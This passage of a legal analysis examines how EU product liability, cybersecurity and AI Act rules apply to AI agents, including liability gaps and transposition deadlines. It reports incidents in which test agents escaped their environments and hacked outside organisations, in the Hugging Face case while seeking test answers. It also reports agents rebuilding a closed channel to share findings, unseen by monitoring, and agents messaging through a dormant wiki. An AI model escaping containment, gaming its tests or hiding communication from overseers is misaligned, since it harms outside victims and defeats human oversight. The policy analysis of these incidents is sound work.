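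Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in a debate in October 2026. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak argued that a manufacturer is liable when its phone charger explodes, and wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also said repeatedly that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

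Neither side's argument quite fits the problem, because the Product Liability Directive already covers an agent that burns down a house, just as it covers a charger that does, and the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation. A new law would add most by dealing with losses the directive excludes, such as those from the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, which Stanciuc mentions. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive, however strong its evidence, because it is a company.

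### Which countries have transposed the directive

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Januschewsky reports that the Bundestag passed Germany's implementing law on 8 October and that Germany published it on 27 October. Nicolas (2026) explains in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law takes effect on 9 December and expressly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems.

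Austria will probably be late. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in October and consulted on it until 12 November, but according to Januschewsky there was still no government bill on 4 December. The draft would apply to products that go on the market after 8 December.

The Netherlands, Sweden and Finland were the first to start transposing the Product Liability Directive, and had taken formal steps by May 2025, according to CMS. But only about a third of member states had published draft laws by June 2026, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so several will probably miss the deadline. In *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, Rossi and Morales think delays are realistic in France and Spain, because both have often transposed directives late and have unstable governments.

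A delay matters because a directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another. If an agent deletes an Austrian's photographs before the new law takes effect, the owner cannot rely directly on the directive in a claim against the maker. Austrian courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that law was written for physical goods, and lawyers disputed whether it covered software. The owner might also have a claim against the Austrian state for transposing the directive late, but recovering 600 euros that way would be slow.

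A vendor cannot avoid the new rules by being based in a country that is late in adopting them. Under EU rules on cross-border claims, the law of the country where the injured person lives normally applies if the product was marketed there. An Austrian vendor that sells a file agent to German consumers should therefore expect German law to apply to their claims from 9 December, even if Austria has not adopted the new rules by then.

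## Cases that fall between the laws

An AI agent can do damage that none of the three laws required its maker to prevent. This can happen when an agent escapes from its developer's tests, when an installed agent makes a harmful mistake, when customers reach an agent only through a website, and when agents from different makers do harm together. The Commission could narrow the first gap with guidance. The others mostly result from choices European Union legislators made, so closing them fully would take new legislation.

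### An agent that escapes during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased OpenAI model. They were looking for the answers to their test. Days later, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) explains that the model had guessed credentials it judged to be within the scope of the test.

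The Cyber Resilience Act gives the developer no duties in such a case, because a company that is only testing an agent has not supplied it to anyone. But the Act may give duties to the manufacturer of software that the agent exploits. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had to report a flaw in its product that a "malicious actor" exploits. It is unclear whether an escaped test agent counts as one, but the manufacturer sees an outsider breaking in, so it should probably report the flaw and might have 24 hours to send a warning.

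The Product Liability Directive is unlikely to help the victims. Companies cannot claim under it, and a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that a manufacturer can also argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether a developer need only say it did not want the escape, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent it.

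#### What the AI Act requires of model companies

The AI Act is the most relevant of the three laws because it places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 55, these providers must test their models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's computing threshold, or of learning that it will.

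The voluntary Code of Practice for these models adds detail, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code's incident duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, including before the model is in use. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

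Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

#### Whether the testing exemption applies

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, in the copy kept by the legal database ETO AGORA, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system conforms. An agent that escapes onto the internet is acting in the real world, but its developer is not running such a trial. A developer that deliberately gives an agent internet access during a test comes closer to doing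 so.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model creates a further difficulty for the Commission, because it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (quoted in Open Future, 2025). An unreleased model may therefore fall outside the definition, in which case Article 55 would not apply to it.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He also thinks it is a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. Küsters, of the think tank CEP, similarly argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to models already on the market, so developers have no clear channel for reporting an escape by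 an unreleased model.

Bot Mutiny quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying that the Commission will not enforce the AI Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the escaped model to a virus that has leaked from a laboratory. The aim is sensible, but the Act's wording gives it little support, because the duties depend on a company supplying a model and nobody supplies an escaped agent. The comparison also weakens the Commission's position, because the AI Act exempts the testing phase, while EU law on genetically modified microorganisms regulates the laboratory itself. The laboratory's operator must assess the risks, contain the organisms and report accidents.

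The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including tests like these, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Recital 97 gives this some support. It releases a company's own model from the model duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, which implies that other internal uses can count. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, also sees a case for applying the Act once a company deploys a system internally. This argument would be fairly strong against a company whose unreleased agents already do its daily work, but weaker against one that is only testing them, because the exemption expressly covers testing and a recital cannot override it.

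A third argument is based on when providers' duties apply. The Commission told Soares that they run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, give the same starting point. If a company later sells the model, an escape during testing could be evidence that the company assessed the risks badly. But these duties may never apply to a model that never goes on sale. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it never released.

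The Commission's best argument is probably that the exemption for activity before release no longer covered the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, if it was already on the EU market when it took part in the attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. An escape involving only unreleased models would be much harder to bring under the Act, even though those models are often a developer's most capable.

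#### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office has acted as if it has at least some authority over these incidents. It first sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their incidents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said on 14 October that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

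Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies.

Two other OpenAI incidents show how much reporting depends on the developer. According to Soares, the Commission has said that OpenAI failed to file a required report about models that escaped from testing in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes code. OpenAI did file a report about agents that used a dormant German wiki to exchange messages for two months. Outside researchers discovered those agents, and nobody has shown that the agents caused measurable harm, so The Next Web doubts that any fixed reporting deadline applied.

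Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Scannell therefore understated the AI Office's powers when telling MLex that it cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. But withdrawing a model has no effect if it was never on the market.

#### How to close the gap

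Legislators chose to exempt research but probably did not have escapes in mind. Küsters proposes that the Commission clarify how developers should report serious incidents that occur before release, through the Code of Practice, guidance on Article 55 or a dedicated mechanism. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents involving test flights as well as certified aircraft.

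The Code is probably the quickest route, because signatories can accept a duty that the Act may not impose. Guidance would also help where a released model was involved. Neither can bind a company that has put no model on the EU market and has signed nothing. To bind such a company, legislators would have to amend the Act. A short amendment could keep the exemption but require developers of the largest models to report any test that affects outside systems. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that it would need updating if the exemption covers escapes. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that regulators could go further than reporting and restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problem.

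The Commission does not think it needs new rules. A spokesperson said the EU already has "everything in place", according to Soares. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the powers exist but wants the AI Office to have more staff, expertise and political backing. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect.

A better argument for restraint is that strict rules on testing could lead developers to test or disclose less. This matters because much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from the two companies involved. But a duty to report only incidents that affect outsiders would add little to that risk, because the victim may already know about the incident. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI did.

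### An installed agent that harms someone by mistake

Suppose the installed invoice agent wrongly classifies a self-employed cleaner's monthly bills as duplicates and leaves three in a row unpaid. The cleaner falls behind with the rent and loses the flat. The agent stayed within its permissions, and nobody attacked it.

The Cyber Resilience Act's security duties do not cover ordinary mistakes, the agent is not high-risk under the AI Act, and the directive does not cover purely financial loss. The cleaner can still demand that the company pay the outstanding bills with interest, but might not recover the cost of losing the flat.

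#### The General Product Safety Regulation

The most obvious law to fill this gap is the General Product Safety Regulation, a 2023 law that requires consumer products to be safe where no more specific EU rules cover the risk. It probably does not cover software on its own, because it defines a product as an "item" intended for consumers or likely to be used by them, and "item" most naturally means a physical thing. The Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive expressly mention software, but this definition does not. The Regulation does require businesses to consider a product's learning functions and cybersecurity, but physical products such as toys and thermostats can have both, so this requirement does not show that the Regulation covers software on its own.

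A court could reasonably hold that an installed consumer agent must meet the safety requirement of the General Product Safety Regulation. Recital 166 of the AI Act calls the Regulation a "safety net" for AI systems that are related to products and are not high-risk. Article 11 of the Cyber Resilience Act also applies much of the Regulation to products with digital elements, including pure software, for risks that the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover. But Article 11 is written as an exception to a rule that would otherwise stop parts of the Regulation from applying, and it does not change the definition of a product. It therefore probably covers only things that were already products under the Regulation. The Commission could clarify this in guidance, but only a court could settle it.

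Even the broader reading would not help the cleaner, because the Regulation protects the health and safety of consumers, and the invoice agent is a business tool that caused a financial loss. The dispute matters more for a consumer agent, such as one that manages someone's medicine reminders and fails to remind them to take a dose.

#### Whether any law acts before the sale

Nannini and colleagues' survey of agents mostly supports the conclusion that, for ordinary business agents, no law acting before sale covers this kind of harm. For customer service agents that can issue refunds, for example, they list the AI Act's transparency duties, data protection law and the rules for online platforms, plus the high-risk rules if the agent takes part in credit or insurance decisions. None of the first three sets a minimum accuracy for refunds.

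The conclusion is too broad, though. An agent that serves as a machine's safety component or counts as a medical device must meet safety requirements before sale, whether or not anyone attacks it.

Data protection law also imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs. The company that uses the invoice agent must keep the cleaner's personal data accurate and build safeguards into its processing from the start. If the agent's refusal to pay is a fully automated decision that significantly affects the cleaner, the cleaner may be able to demand that a person review it. A breach can lead to compensation, including for financial loss. But these duties fall mainly on the company that uses the agent, and the vendor can sell its program without meeting them. They also protect only individuals, so a cleaning firm with twenty employees could not rely on them for its own losses.

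No EU law requires the vendor of an ordinary agent to show before sale that the agent rarely makes harmful mistakes, so a narrower version of the claim is correct.

#### Choice, guidance or legislation

Legislators deliberately limited the AI Act's main requirements to listed uses. The Commission can add uses only within areas already on the list, and none of those areas includes paying suppliers. Guidance cannot extend the list either. Article 95 of the Act encourages voluntary codes under which makers of systems outside the high-risk category apply some of the high-risk requirements, so vendors could commit to accuracy tests without waiting for a new law.

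A modest law could require vendors of agents that move money or change records without approval to measure and publish the agents' error rates. The case against even this is fairly strong. A business customer can try the agent on last year's bills before buying it and can negotiate a remedy for mistakes. Ordinary accounting programs also make errors, and an error rate measured on the vendor's own test bills may be a poor guide to the rate on a customer's bills. The best reason for a rule is that errors can harm people like the cleaner, who had no part in choosing the agent and no contract with its vendor.

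### The same agent on a website

Suppose that in 2028 one vendor sells the invoice agent as an installed program, and another, with ten employees, offers an identical agent only through a website. A criminal's email tricks each agent into making a fraudulent payment.

The first vendor had to assess its agent's security before selling it, and must now send an early warning within 24 hours. The second vendor had to do neither, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover its agent and NIS2 does not cover a company that small. The authorities may therefore learn about the attack from only the first vendor. The AI Act does not help in either case because the agents are not high-risk, and the Product Liability Directive does not help because the loss is purely financial.

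This gap is also deliberate, because legislators chose to leave such services to NIS2. The Commission could still improve the rules for larger providers without new legislation. In 2024 it adopted an implementing regulation with detailed NIS2 security measures for cloud providers and others, and it could add measures for keys that a service holds for its customers. Small vendors could use voluntary certification, which can cover services as well as products under the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act. If a suitable scheme existed, certification would give buyers something to check.

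Only legislators can impose binding duties on the ten-person company. Small firms often cannot afford such duties, which is one of the usual arguments against imposing them. The other, that small firms rarely do much harm, is a poor guide when the firm provides agents. If the website vendor has 10,000 customers and each allows payments of 20,000 euros a day, ten people control access to 200 million euros a day. That supports dropping the NIS2 size threshold for such services, though authorities would find a test based on permissions harder to apply than a count of staff.

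### Agents that cause harm together

Suppose a man installs two commercial agents from different makers. One frees space on his laptop by deleting files that have a backup, and the other cuts his storage bill by deleting backups of files that are still on the laptop. Each agent checks that the other copy exists before it deletes anything, and keeps deleted files for 30 days. Both agents happen to check the same 2,000 home videos at the same moment, and each then deletes its copy. The man notices six weeks later, after both agents have stopped keeping the deleted files.

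Both agents may comply with the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act's closest requirement is that a product must minimise its negative impact on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. This would be relevant if an agent overwhelmed another company's server with requests, but it does not cover deleted videos. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply to either agent.

The Product Liability Directive covers the destruction of private files, so the man's claim depends on whether at least one agent was defective. Each maker can argue that its agent made a sensible check and kept the files for a month. The man can reply that courts must consider how products will foreseeably affect each other, and that two clean-up tools on one computer are likely to interact. He has a decent chance, because programmers have long known that two programs can interfere in this way. If the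 court finds one agent defective, its maker owes him full compensation even though the other agent contributed. If it finds neither defective, he gets nothing, which would also be the probable result in a case where nobody could have foreseen the interaction.

He may also struggle to prove what happened, because each log records a correct check followed by a permitted deletion, and the problem appears only when the exact times are compared. Nannini and colleagues list transparency across chains of several parties as a compliance problem specific to agents.

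The OpenAI incident is some evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together. According to Küsters, agents in separate test runs began to share their discoveries through an internal software tool. OpenAI closed that route, but a model still running rebuilt it within two days, and the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour apparently missed it. All the agents were OpenAI's, so the incident does not show how often agents from different developers cause harm together.

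The gap is smaller when one company sells the agents as a package, because that company is the package's manufacturer and must assess the combination. The gap remains when a user installs agents separately, or when agents of different businesses interact, such as a supplier's billing agent and a customer's invoice agent.

A technical standard could solve part of the problem by giving each task a number that every agent records, requiring accurate times in logs, and letting one agent reserve a file so that another cannot delete it. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires logging, so a harmonised standard could cover the logs at least in part. Reserving files to prevent accidents goes beyond the Act's security requirements, so that feature would be voluntary for makers.

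Legislators could go further and make all the makers in a chain share the loss when nobody can show which agent was at fault. But each maker would then be liable for products it did not choose and could not fully test. The 30 products in the AI Agent Index alone can be combined into 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Makers might respond by blocking outside agents, which would favour large companies that sell complete sets of agents. It is too early for such a rule, especially since courts can already presume a defect when proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely. Common logs should come first, because they would also show how often these accidents happen. The AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible subject for its work in November, according to Uuk, and could take this up.

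### Which law applies in each case

The table assumes that the security requirements and the high-risk duties have started to apply. "Before" and "after" refer to the harm.

| Case | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escapes during testing | Developer: no duties. Maker of software the agent exploits: may have to report, after | Model provider: before and after, but lawyers dispute whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models | Developer: probably not liable |
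| Installed agent makes a harmful mistake | Vendor: before and after, for security only | Vendor: no high-risk duties | Vendor: after, if a defect causes injury or damages property or private data; not for purely financial loss |
| Website-only agent | Vendor: generally no duties | Vendor: before and after, with full duties only if the agent is high-risk | Vendor: after, on the same terms as for an installed agent |
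| Agents from different makers cause harm together | Each maker of an installed agent: before and after, for its own product's security | Each provider: before and after, with full duties only if its agent is high-risk | Any maker whose agent is defective: after, for the whole of the covered damage |
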